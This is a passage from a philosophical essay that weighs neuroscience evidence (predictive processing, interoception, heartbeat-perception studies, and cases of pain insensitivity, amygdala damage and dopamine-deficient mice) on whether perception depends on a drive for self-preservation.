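People are much more tempted to read feeling into the behaviour of mammals, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks this temptation misled his own field for decades. In the standard experiment, a rat hears a tone and gets a mild electric shock. After a few repetitions, it freezes at the tone alone, and its blood pressure rises. LeDoux helped trace the pathway for this response, in which signals travel from the ear to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and then to brainstem areas that control freezing and the heart. In 1984 he and his colleagues reported that rats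 still learned the response after losing their auditory cortex, but not after damage to the earlier relay stations for sound.

Researchers called this the brain's fear system, and so did LeDoux. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012) he proposed the name *survival circuits* instead. A survival circuit detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and organises the body's response to it. LeDoux lists circuits for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, temperature and reproduction. (The last of these means that even "survival" circuits aren't only about the individual's survival.)

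He distinguishes the circuit's activity from felt fear for several reasons. People's palms sweat at threatening pictures that flash by too fast for them to report seeing anything. Drugs that make rats less timid have often done little to make patients feel less anxious. And organisms were defending themselves long before there were brains, so defence alone isn't evidence of fear. In his view, a person feels fear when other parts of the brain, mainly in the cortex, combine the threat, the body's reaction and the knowledge that *I* am the one in danger.

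Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, disagreed, because he thought the ancient circuits below the cortex produce the feelings themselves. Rats will work to turn off electrical stimulation at brain sites where it triggers flight, and some patients reported terror when surgeons stimulated similar sites. Solms and colleagues build on this tradition when they trace all consciousness to felt needs. LeDoux can reply that an animal may learn to end a stimulus without feeling it, and that the patients had a cortex that could interpret what was happening to them. The patients' reports seem to me hard to dismiss, but they can't show where in the brain the terror arose.

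If LeDoux is right, people have to perceive a threat, and be aware that they are its target, before they can feel afraid of it. This is close to the Stoics' view that perception comes first and concern for oneself follows from it, and it would rule out felt fear as a foundation for perception. On Panksepp's view, feeling could be much older and more basic. Even then, the rats without an auditory cortex suggest that reacting to a sound as a threat is partly separate from analysing it as a sound.

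### Does metabolism count as a drive?

A defender of the perception premise can concede nearly all of this and look for the drive in the chemistry of cells. The salmon and the octopus stop eating, but their cells keep making proteins and pumping out waste until they die. Felt fear may be rare and the urge to flee intermittent, but every active organism maintains itself chemically.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, develops this idea into a theory of why things are good or bad for an organism. A river and a flame also persist while matter flows through them, but an outside force, such as gravity, keeps them going. Heylighen argues that in living things, evolution has turned this force into an internal drive to maintain, repair and reproduce the organism, and that things are good or bad for the organism depending on whether they help or hinder this. Even the first cells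 needed a membrane that let food in and kept poisons out, which Heylighen regards as a primitive value system.

More complex organisms also have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, so selection can work without the animal dying. Pain is a selector that stands in for injury. In this scheme, perception is a way of choosing well at a distance, since an animal that sees a thorn bush can avoid even the pain.

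The spider is a problem for this theory. Heylighen treats survival, growth and reproduction as aspects of one self-producing process, but spawning ends a salmon's self-production and starts thousands of separate self-producing processes. And if vicarious selectors stand in for natural selection, they select for what it favours, which is reproductive success. On Heylighen's own account, then, the most basic value would be fitness, and self-maintenance would be good only as far as it served fitness.

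The membrane is also less discriminating than the theory suggests. Arsenate is poisonous, but it enters *E. coli* through the phosphate channels because it closely resembles phosphate. The membrane sorts molecules by shape and charge, and the result is usually good for the cell. The filter in a dialysis machine also sorts molecules in a way that benefits the patient, but it has no values. Heylighen could reply that the cell makes its own membrane, but then the value again comes from self-production, not from sorting.

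Metabolism partly fits the argument about machines, because it is intrinsic, every known animal that perceives has it, and today's computers don't. But a drive is a tendency to *act* to stay in existence, and much of metabolism is chemistry that simply continues while its supplies last. Heylighen calls metabolism an "inherent urge", which makes it sound like hunger. Hunger can make an animal cross a barrier, whereas the chemistry in a liver cell doesn't make the animal go anywhere until receptors and nerves have registered a shortage, and by then the animal is already detecting something.

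Heylighen's own conclusions about AI mainly concern values and feeling. He argues that a language model has preferences acquired from people but no process of its own that a prompt could help or harm, so it has nothing to feel good or bad about. Someone could accept that and still think that a system without metabolism represents objects accurately.

A patient under general anaesthetic still metabolises but sees nothing of the operation. That doesn't refute the premise, but a defender still has to explain what metabolism contributes to perceiving, beyond keeping the perceiver alive. Everyone who writes a letter by hand is metabolising, yet nobody thinks metabolism is part of writing. Jonas argued that perceiving is different, but the fact that all organisms metabolise adds nothing to his argument.

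## Does regulating the body shape what people perceive?

Every known animal that perceives also metabolises, but this doesn't show what staying alive contributes to perceiving. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth proposes that the brain perceives by predicting its own sensory signals, and that it uses the same kind of prediction to keep the body alive. Seth suggests that brains may have evolved this predictive ability to keep the body alive.

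### Perception as a best guess

The signals that reach the brain don't settle what caused them. A toy car on a table and a real one across a field can cast the same image on the retina. Seth draws on *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which the brain deals with this by guessing:

1. The brain has a model of the world, which generates predictions about what the senses will deliver.
2. The senses deliver something a little different. The difference is the prediction error.
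3. The brain revises its guess so that the error shrinks.
4. It can also shrink the error by acting, for instance by turning the head to bring an expected face into view. This is *active inference*.

How far the guess moves depends on how reliable the expectation and the signal are. Statisticians measure reliability by *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. If the uncertainty on both sides follows a bell curve, the best estimate is

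estimate = (P × prior + S × signal) / (P + S)

Here the prior is what the brain expected, P is the precision of the prior and S is the precision of the signal.

Suppose someone walking home expects their gate to be 10 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so P is 0.25. Their visual reading is 16 metres. On a clear day that reading has a standard deviation of 1 metre, so S is 1 and the combined estimate is 14.8 metres. In fog the standard deviation is 4 metres, so S drops to 0.0625 and the combined estimate is 11.2 metres, much closer to the expected 10 metres.

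Seth claims that people consciously experience the estimate rather than the raw signal, which is why he calls conscious perception a "controlled hallucination". For example, the inside of a hollow mask usually looks like a face bulging outwards, plausibly because a lifetime of seeing ordinary faces has made people strongly expect that shape.

The formula has no term for bodily needs. Navigation software uses much the same rule to combine a ship's predicted position with a satellite reading. If bodily need matters to perception on Seth's account, something other than the formula has to explain why.

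### From finding out to keeping steady

Bodily regulation enters Seth's account through *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal condition. Signals from the heart, gut and blood vessels are ambiguous, like those from the eyes and ears, and Seth proposes that the brain infers their causes in the same way. Emotions and moods may be its best guesses about the state of the body. But sensing body temperature accurately is of little use unless something also keeps it in the right range. Seth therefore distinguishes *epistemic* inference, which aims to find out what is there, from *instrumental* inference, which aims at control.

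The same precision-weighted average describes both perception and regulation. Suppose the brain's prior is that the body is at 37 °C, but sensors report 38 °C. If the prior and the signal are equally precise, the brain revises its estimate to 37.5 °C. If the prior is 99 times as precise as the signal, the estimate is (99 × 37 + 38) / 100, or 37.01 °C. An error of almost one degree remains between the estimate and the signal, and the body can remove it only by changing the signal, in this case by sweating. The nearly fixed prior therefore acts as a set point. If each minute of sweating removed a fifth of the remaining error, about a tenth of a degree would be left after ten minutes.

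Real bodies also act before anything has gone wrong. Blood pressure rises briefly as a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Physiologists call this stability through change *allostasis*, and Seth suggests that predictive brains originally evolved to achieve it.

A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 gives some support to the idea that regulating the body shapes perception. It states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. An animal that regulates its body well would then need something like a model of it, and evolution could have extended that model to the animal's surroundings. But the theorem doesn't imply that modelling a system requires controlling it. Astronomers, for example, model the Moon's orbit well enough to predict eclipses without controlling the Moon.

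The arithmetic also does little to support the perception premise. The walker's guess about the gate is useful because it changes with the evidence, but a prior works as a set point because evidence barely changes it. In the temperature example, the brain keeps "expecting" 37 °C whatever the sensors detect. The error still varies with the real temperature and makes the body sweat, but a thermostat also responds to this kind of error.

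Seth also observes that different kinds of experience feel different in ways that match the two kinds of inference. Visual experience presents objects laid out in space, which fits finding out what is there. Emotional experience feels good or bad, which fits control. This is plausible, but it means that the part of the theory that explains what is distinctive about seeing doesn't mention survival. To connect seeing with survival, Seth suggests that a minimal, shapeless feeling of being alive may underlie every other experience. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* dismisses this as obvious nonsense. That seems too quick, since people do sometimes describe such a state after long meditation, but much more evidence would be needed to establish that the feeling is present whenever anyone sees something.

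Seth limits his argument to conscious perception and explicitly excludes sensitivity to the world in general, so it is compatible with the claim that a machine detects things. He doesn't use the term "perceptual representation", but his argument is based on how experiences feel and gives no reason to deny that something that feels nothing can have such representations.

### The free energy principle

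So far all the regulating goes on in brains. To extend the idea to single cells, Seth relies on the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing stays within a small range of states. There are many more ways for its molecules to be arranged in which it would be dead.
2. So for any kind of organism, some sensory states are likely and others are very unlikely. The *surprisal* of a state is −ln p, where p is its probability. (This is a statistical quantity and has nothing to do with feeling surprised.) If a fish has wet gills 99.9 percent of the time, wet gills have a surprisal of about 0.001 and dry gills one of about 6.9.
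3. An organism that lasts must keep its average surprisal low.
4. It can't calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its signals. But there is a quantity it can calculate that is never smaller than surprisal, the *variational free energy*:

F = surprisal + the gap between the organism's present guess and the best possible guess

5. A better guess shrinks the gap, and a suitable action lowers the surprisal. Perceiving and staying alive turn out to be two ways of reducing one number.

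Under some standard simplifying assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors weighted by their precision, which connects the free energy principle to the brain. The principle should also apply to a cell, which stays within a small range of states as it keeps rebuilding itself and its membrane. Seth concludes that metabolism and perception may, in some physical sense, involve the same free energy.

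This last step is the most doubtful. Free energy in chemistry is an amount of energy, measured in joules, while variational free energy is a property of probabilities. The two are physically connected, since erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Seth cites this as evidence that inference requires metabolic energy. But a laptop also uses energy to erase bits, and far more per bit, so the connection isn't specific to living things. Seth acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the equivalence means and about the principle's larger claims.

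The principle also seems to apply to too many things. In 2020 Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg showed that they could describe the governor of a steam engine as performing active inference. The governor is a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If the mathematics of perception fits the governor, the fact that it also fits a cell is weak evidence that the cell perceives. The philosopher Matthias Michel makes a similar point about consciousness in a reply to Seth, which the blog post quotes. He says that sponges and yeast would minimise free energy too, and that, for all anyone knows, the unconscious processes in a human brain also do.

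A supporter can fairly answer that a principle may be true of everything that lasts and still help us understand brains, but such a principle doesn't distinguish things that perceive from things that don't. Godfrey-Smith's example of the funnel-web spider counts against prediction as a theory of everything animals do, but he allows that many animals may perceive by prediction, which seems a sensible distinction.

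### Damasio and Solms on feeling

Other neuroscientists think consciousness starts with feeling. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), Damasio and Damasio argue that bacteria and plants sense and respond but don't represent the situation they are in, and don't know that they have sensed anything. Animals with nervous systems can feel hunger, thirst, pain or well-being. Damasio and Damasio call these homeostatic feelings the "inaugural" events of consciousness, because each one lets an animal know that it exists and how it is doing. If the animal also forms images of its surroundings, the feelings give it a point of view on them.

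They support this with anatomy. Many of the nerve fibres that carry signals from inside the body have little or no insulation, and some of the cells lie outside the barrier that shields the brain from chemicals in the blood. The body's chemistry therefore acts on these neurons directly. The nervous system can act on the body in turn. After an injury, for example, it produces pain and also releases substances that dull the pain. It has no such exchange with the outside world, since seeing a broken window does not repair it.

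This may well explain why bodily feelings are so pervasive and hard to ignore. It is less clear that close contact between nerves and blood explains why there is any feeling at all, since liver cells are in close contact with blood too. In this account, images of the surroundings are also separate from feeling. Feeling makes them *someone's* images, and perhaps makes them conscious, but Damasio and Damasio don't claim that it affects their accuracy.

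Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, gives the reasons for treating affect as a condition of conscious perception. Perceiving and remembering often go on without awareness, Solms points out, so no explanation of how they work will reveal why some of it is conscious. Feeling seems different: "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling"? (LeDoux, who separates survival circuits from felt fear, would agree with that much.)

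Solms's main evidence comes from brain damage. Children with hydranencephaly are born with most of their cerebral cortex missing. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families of such children, aged ten months to five years, and saw the children laugh, fuss and prefer particular toys and tunes. But a very small injury to the upper brainstem can put anyone into a coma. Solms also relies on the brain stimulation results that impressed Panksepp, and on drugs that change people's moods by acting on the brainstem's chemical messengers. He concludes that consciousness begins in the brainstem and consists of feeling.

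Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who looked for consciousness in the cortex, thinks the brainstem enables consciousness without producing it, much as a building's main fuse lets the televisions work but doesn't produce the pictures. Solms replies that the children's emotions can't come from a cortex they largely lack. If their behaviour is a reliable sign of emotion, that is a good answer, and it suggests there can be feeling with very little perception of objects. But the perception premise requires that there can't be conscious perception without feeling. Coma doesn't establish this, because a brainstem injury that causes coma removes both at once.

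Solms also offers a mathematical account of affect. In simplified form, with *e* for the prediction error and ω for its precision, free energy is

F = ½ (ωe² − ln ω)

If the error is 2 and the precision is 1, F is 2. If the brain can't reduce the error, it can still lower F by reducing its confidence in the prediction. Lowering the precision to ¼, for example, brings F down to about 1.19. Solms identifies affect with this adjustment of confidence when the prediction concerns a bodily need. In his account, growing uncertainty about whether a need will be met feels bad, and shrinking uncertainty feels good.

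Engineers build filters that adjust their own precision in this way, and hardly anyone thinks they have feelings. Solms would agree, since he denies that thermostats, and even many living things, have feelings. In his view, an organism feels its needs when routine fails, provided it also has several needs to choose between, such as hunger and fatigue, that it can't measure on one scale. But he concedes that something unfelt could conceivably do the same job if evolution had found another way, much as an animal can move without legs. So affect is how vertebrates handle the problem, but it needn't be part of perception itself.

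### Heartbeats and faint stimuli

If the brain's monitoring of the body contributes to conscious perception, changes in that monitoring should affect what people notice. The heart is convenient for testing this because it sends the brain a signal about once a second, and researchers can pick out the brain's response to each beat.

Someone may report more faint stimuli because they perceive them better or because they have become readier to say yes. Researchers can distinguish the two by including trials with no stimulus, since a person who is merely readier to say yes will also report more stimuli that aren't there. In psychology, *sensitivity* is how well someone tells trials with a stimulus from trials without one, and *criterion* is how ready they are to say yes.

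In 2014 Hyeong-Dong Park, Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields of 17 people's brains while showing them a striped pattern so faint that they noticed it only some of the time. People were more likely to see the pattern when their brain's response to heartbeats just before it appeared was larger. In *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs* (2017), Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues put the difference in detection at 5 to 10 percentage points, about as much as they had found when they directed people's attention to the right place. When the response was larger, people's sensitivity to the pattern was 8 percent higher, but their criterion for reporting it didn't change. They reported a pattern on only 2.6 percent of the trials that had none. Their heart rate, blood pressure and breathing were the same whether they saw the pattern or missed it, so the difference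 was in the brain's response to the heart.

Tallon-Baudry and colleagues think the explanation involves the subject of experience, the "I" in "I have seen the pattern". The heart and the gut produce their own rhythms and constantly send signals to the brain, which could use them to mark experiences as belonging to one subject. This gives little support to a self-preservation drive, because the researchers say the signals don't have to indicate any change in the body's condition. The signals work like the ticking of a clock, so something without needs could also produce them.

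The best-known follow-up used touch. Al, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials*, gave 37 people weak electrical pulses to the index or middle finger on 800 of 960 trials. After each trial the participants said whether they had felt a pulse and which finger it was on. Al and colleagues compared pulses that came while the heart was contracting (systole) with pulses that came late in the cycle, while it was relaxed (diastole):

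| | Systole | Diastole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulses felt | 49.53% | 52.41% |
| False alarms | 8.50% | 8.19% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| Correct finger | 73.27% | 73.68% |

The differences in pulses felt and in sensitivity were statistically significant, and the other two weren't. Twenty-seven of the 37 participants felt more pulses in diastole. The effect was small, about three more pulses in a hundred. People also named the right finger on 57 percent of the trials in which they said they had felt nothing, when guessing would give 50 percent, so they evidently picked up some information about the pulse without consciously perceiving it.

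Al and colleagues also measured the brain's response to the heartbeat before each pulse, and found the reverse of what Park's team had found. A larger response went with fewer pulses felt and a stricter criterion, but no change in sensitivity. Al and colleagues suggest that people sometimes attended to the inside of their bodies, which would strengthen the response to the heartbeat and make them miss things outside. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues had rejected that explanation for their own experiment because the larger responses came before successful detections. The two teams' results also differ on the timing of the heartbeat, which did not affect whether people saw the striped pattern.

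Vision and touch may differ, but more recent work gives other reasons for caution. In a 2025 experiment, *Neural and Cardiac Contributions to Perceptual Suppression During Cycling*, people rested or pedalled while watching a target that sometimes vanished from awareness, and the brain's response to heartbeats didn't reliably predict whether they would see it. Steinfath, Azanova and colleagues (2026), in *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG*, reviewed 132 studies of such responses. Fewer than a third had enough statistical power to detect effects of the size usual in this field, and the reported effects varied widely in timing and location. The heart's electrical field is a particular problem because it reaches the sensors on the head at every beat, so averaging over many heartbeats doesn't remove it as it removes other noise.

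The preprint *Phase confusion* notes that, in studies of the heart's phases, some researchers define systole by the electrocardiogram and others by when the heart's signals should reach the brain, so one study's systole can be another's diastole. *I sync, therefore I am*, a review from June 2026, cites weaker responses to pain, sound, sight and touch during systole, but also emotional stimuli that reach awareness faster then. Similarly, in a 2025 experiment by Ozturk, McFadyen and Azevedo, reported in *Cardiac Signals Facilitate the Breakthrough to Awareness of Emotional Stimuli*, signals from the heart helped emotional faces reach awareness, although people didn't necessarily become better at telling the faces apart.

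Al's result on timing is probably the most solid of these, because it agrees with several other studies of touch. One explanation is that the brain predicts the throb that each heartbeat sends through the body and suppresses it, along with any faint pulse that coincides with it. If so, the body's contribution to touch is a disturbance that the brain has to cancel out. People felt more when the heart was quiet, so the result doesn't suggest that a perceiver without a heart would be at a disadvantage.

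### Do thirsty people see water as closer?

Thirst is a much better example of a drive than the heartbeat is, and in 2010 the psychologists Emily Balcetis and David Dunning reported that it makes water look closer. They made some students thirsty with salty pretzels, let others drink as much water as they liked, and asked each student to estimate the distance to a bottle of water. The thirsty students estimated about 25 inches on average, and the others about 28. Balcetis and Dunning concluded that people see things they want as closer, which would encourage them to go and get them.

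Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl examined many findings of this kind in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) and argued that none of them convincingly showed a change in what people see. A thirsty student may see the bottle where it is but *judge* it to be closer. Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. In earlier experiments, people wearing a heavy backpack had rated hills as steeper. Frank Durgin and colleagues told some of their participants that the backpack held equipment for recording muscle activity, and those participants did not show the effect.

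One of Firestone and Scholl's tests uses what they call the El Greco fallacy. A defect in El Greco's eyes can't explain why he painted elongated figures, as people once speculated, because his canvas would have looked elongated too and the distortions would have cancelled out. Other researchers had found that people who remembered doing something wrong rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl had people answer by choosing a patch of grey instead of a number. If guilt darkened what people see, it would darken the patches as well, and the effect should vanish. The effect remained, so it must have come from something other than vision.

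The critique leaves open whether need sometimes changes what people see, and Balcetis and Dunning had anticipated part of it by also having people throw a beanbag at an object on the floor. The throws fell shorter when the object was desirable. Firestone and Scholl accept that hunger or thirst can direct attention, so a hungry person may well notice a bakery that others walk past. They reject the stronger claim that wanting the bread changes how it looks once the person is attending to it.

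Their criticism is aimed at the influence of thoughts and wishes, and the phase of the heartbeat is neither. Al and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which wouldn't rise just because people were readier to say yes. But the change in criterion that accompanied larger brain responses to the heartbeat could easily be a change in judgement. The body also doesn't seem to distort perceived distance very readily. In the virtual reality experiment *No cardiac phase bias for threat-related distance perception under naturalistic conditions*, people judged how far away threatening and harmless animals were, and the phase of the heartbeat made no difference to their judgements of either.

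### From influence to requirement

Even if all the positive findings were correct, they would not show that perceiving depends constitutively on regulating a body. We would expect bodily influences on perception if it did, but also if the brain does both jobs and lets one interfere with the other. Similarly, a candle flickers both when it is short of oxygen and when it is in a draught, so the flickering alone does not show that it needs oxygen but not the draught.

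To test whether perception requires the body's influence, someone has to remove that influence and see whether perception stops. *The Mind From Within*, a review from August 2026, describes experiments in which people found it harder to see images that flashed in time with their own heartbeats. This effect disappears in patients with damage to the front of the insula, a part of the cortex that receives signals from the internal organs, but they can still see. In 2011, surgeons in Houston replaced the heart of a dying man, Craig Lewis, with two pumps that moved his blood in a steady stream. He had no pulse for the remaining weeks of his life, but he woke up and talked with his family.

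These cases are evidence against the claim that perception requires heartbeats, or this particular effect of them. They don't test the broader claim about regulating the body, since Lewis still had a gut, lungs and body chemistry that his brain was helping to regulate. Seth could add that Lewis's neurons were keeping themselves alive throughout. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues doubt that anyone could cut off all the signals even from a person's heart and blood vessels, because those signals reach the brain by several routes, including the vagus nerve and the spinal cord, and the same nerves carry commands in the other direction. If a person's body stopped regulating itself altogether, the brain would soon die, and the person would stop seeing whether regulation is part of perceiving or only keeps the perceiver alive.

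## What happens to perception when pain, fear or motivation is lost?

Researchers can't remove a person's entire self-preservation drive and then test their perception, but disease, injury and genetic engineering sometimes remove part of it and leave the person or animal well enough to test. Pain makes people pull away from things that damage them, fear keeps them from getting close, and motivation makes them seek food. If perception depends constitutively on one of these, it should fail when that one is missing.

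### People who have never felt pain

The best-understood cause of lifelong painlessness is a fault in Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* explains that, in the nerves that respond to damage, the channel amplifies voltage changes that would otherwise be too small to make the nerve fire. Someone who inherits a non-working version of the channel's gene, SCN9A, from both parents has congenital insensitivity to pain. Researchers have found more than 30 such variants, according to *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function*.

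Babies with the condition bite and injure their tongues and lips. Children break bones, burn themselves and bite their fingers, and *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that these injuries help to shorten their lives. Yet their sense of light touch, vibration and joint position is normal, and so are their other senses, except that many of them can't smell.

The missing sense of smell has a molecular explanation. Nerve cells in the nose also use Nav1.7. Without it they still fire when an odour reaches them, but they fail to pass the signal to the next cell, as *Linkage between Increased Nociception and Olfaction via a SCN9A Haplotype* describes. The mutation disables both pain and smell because both rely on Nav1.7. Losing them together therefore doesn't show that smell depends on pain, so it doesn't support the perception premise.

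These people lack one kind of detection, since their nerves don't signal damage. If pain is a way of perceiving damage, they also lack one kind of perception, as blind people do. But the perception premise implies that they should lack other kinds too, and they don't. They have had the condition from birth, so a defender of the premise can't argue that they needed pain to learn to see or hear.

This is good evidence that perception doesn't require pain. We can learn little from it about other drives, because the condition doesn't take away hunger, thirst or fear.

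### Feeling pain and not minding it

In *pain asymbolia*, a rare result of brain damage, people say that something hurts but don't seem to mind. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who smiled and winced a little when they pricked her palm. She said, "Oh, pain, that hurts," then laughed and held the hand out further, according to an account quoted in *Passé Pains*. She could tell sharp from dull all over her body. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases since then at about 30.

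In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described the largest group, six patients whose basic senses were working. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, the patients didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body or react normally to threatening gestures, and five also ignored spoken threats. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and didn't seem worried about this.

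The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that the damage cuts the route from the areas that process touch to those that produce emotion. On that view, the patient gets the sensory part of pain without the unpleasant part. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, the philosopher Colin Klein proposes a broader loss, in which these patients can no longer care about their bodily integrity. This would explain why they don't mind a pinprick and why they also ignore a threatening gesture, which causes no pain.

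If Klein is right that people with asymbolia no longer care whether something damages their bodies, the condition is among the most direct human evidence against the perception premise. They can still tell a sharp point from a blunt one and say which hurts.

David Bain, another philosopher, agrees that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies but disagrees with Klein about their pain. Klein thinks the pain is normal and the patients fail to respond to it. Bain points out in *When Pain Isn't Painful*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, that they talk as if it weren't unpleasant in the first place. He argues that not caring about the body removes the unpleasantness. If anything, this strengthens the use of asymbolia against the premise, since on Bain's account the patients lack an unpleasant feeling as well as a concern for their bodies.

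A potentially more important objection comes from Frédérique de Vignemont, who argues that Klein and Bain are wrong about how pain relates to caring about the body. Her argument draws on several clinical cases, including somatoparaphrenia, in which people deny that one of their own limbs belongs to them. If someone could be indifferent to a limb and still find pain in it unpleasant, then unpleasant pain would not depend on bodily care, and indifference to pain would be a poor sign that a person had stopped caring about their body. Klein (2017), in *Pain, care, and the body*, replies that the cases are weak and that pain and bodily care are still linked. Even if de Vignemont is right, the patients' indifference to threats still needs explaining.

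Researchers also disagree about whether people with asymbolia feel pain at all. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind think the standard description is mistaken, while Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, find their reasons relatively weak. The premise about perception doesn't depend on the answer, because the patient noticed the pinprick whether or not what she felt was pain.

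The bigger problem is how little evidence there is. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that Berthier's patients were all in the acute phase after a stroke, and that nobody has replicated the finding that damage to the insula causes asymbolia. Its own patient had lost much of the insula and the amygdala on both sides and still found pain distressing. The 1988 observations may be right even if the anatomy is wrong, but six people in the days after a stroke are not much to build on. (Klein mentions a more familiar case, that of injured people on morphine, who often say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them.)

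Klein also restricts the loss to the kind of bodily concern that matters for pain, in a passage quoted in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* Someone could therefore stop caring about cuts and burns but still want to eat.

### The woman who wasn't afraid of snakes

The patient S.M. has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. She scores normally on standard tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues describe their attempts to frighten her.

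The researchers first took S.M. to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders, but she went straight to the snakes and held one for more than three minutes. She rubbed its scales, touched its tongue and asked what snakes see when they look at people. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although the shop assistant kept warning her that they could bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula.

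At a haunted house in a former sanatorium, she walked ahead of a group of strangers and called to them to keep up. When actors dressed as monsters jumped out, she laughed, and she frightened one by poking it in the head out of curiosity. She rated her fear at 0 throughout. Ten clips from frightening films also caused her little fear, though other films made her laugh or shout in disgust. Over three months, she rated her emotions on a handheld computer at random times. In all 156 entries, she gave "afraid", "scared" and "fearful" the lowest possible rating.

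S.M. saw the snake well enough to explore it, and she knew it was dangerous. She also said that most people would find the film clips scary. So a person can recognise a threat without feeling threatened. Seneca's hen presumably needed a concern for its own life to recognise a threat, but S.M. can apparently do so, at least in part, through knowledge alone.

Knowing what is dangerous doesn't fully make up for the loss of fear. Feinstein and colleagues say that she has great difficulty noticing approaching danger and learning to avoid it. Attackers have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and police records support her account of how often she has been a victim of crime.

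She also has one well-known perceptual difficulty. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* recounts that S.M. couldn't identify fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, though she managed happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. Adolphs and colleagues later traced this to her not looking at the eyes in the photographs, where most of the information about fear is. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear normally. The instruction directed her attention as the amygdala ordinarily would, which makes this a clear example of the amygdala influencing perception without being part of it.

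### Panic without an amygdala

S.M., who for years had seemed unable to feel any kind of fear, cried for help within seconds of taking one deep breath of air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. She had felt no fear beforehand. Researchers gave the same test to two other women with the same damage. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that all three women panicked, gasped and tried to tear off their masks, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. Unlike many of the volunteers, the women hadn't started sweating before they inhaled the gas, and they described the panic as completely new to them.

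S.M. lacks fear of threats outside her body, but she felt intense fear when the threat came from inside it, as Solms's account of suffocation would predict. So the amygdala isn't necessary for fear, and S.M. has a felt drive to stay alive.

The other two women, identical twins known as B.G. and A.M., later received isoproterenol, a drug like adrenaline that makes the heart race. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) found that it made both twins anxious and gave B.G. a full panic attack. But the twins were less aware of their bodies than the healthy women in the comparison group. Most of those women felt something at 0.5 micrograms, whereas the twins noticed nothing below 2 micrograms. At the highest dose, every healthy woman felt short of breath, but A.M. did not.

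This perceptual loss accompanies a loss of fear, so a defender of the premise might cite it. But it was found in only two people, and most of the differences fell short of statistical significance, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The loss also involves sensing the heart and lungs, whose signals the amygdala receives directly, and nobody reports that the twins have trouble seeing.

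The claim that perception requires a *felt* drive could mean that the perceiver must feel the drive while perceiving, or only that the perceiver must be capable of feeling threatened. S.M.'s case counts against the first version, because she wasn't afraid of the snake while she was admiring it, and presumably she wasn't short of air either. So does the case of anyone who looks at a tree while comfortable. The second version is easier to defend, and S.M.'s panic shows that she meets its requirement.

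### Mice that starve beside food

Fear and pain keep an animal away from harm, but it must also move and eat to stay alive. In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter describe mice they engineered that could not make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The mice were born in the expected numbers but stopped feeding after a few weeks and hardly moved. An injection of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, made them active within minutes, and they then ate more than normal mice. According to Palmiter's *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (2008), each dose restores feeding for about ten hours. Without daily treatment, the mice starve by four weeks of age.

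The treatment that keeps these mice alive wears off, so researchers can test them with almost no dopamine in their brains. In *Reward without dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) offered such mice a choice of drinks and counted their licks by computer. The mice started fewer bouts of licking than normal mice and took fewer licks in total, but they preferred both sugar water and saccharin to plain water. So they could evidently taste the difference and responded to it, even though they would have let themselves starve without treatment.

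Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2005), in *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice*, tested the mice 18 to 24 hours after a dose of L-dopa, when they had less than 1 percent of the normal amount of dopamine. The dopamine-deficient mice flicked their tails out of hot water faster than normal mice did at every temperature. The tail flick is a spinal reflex, so it shows little more than detection of the heat.

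A second experiment asked more of the mice:

1. The team used a box with two rooms. One had black walls and the other white, and they differed in flooring and in scent (cloves or ginger).
2. For three days, each mouse got saltwater injections in one room and morphine in the other, with almost no dopamine in its brain.
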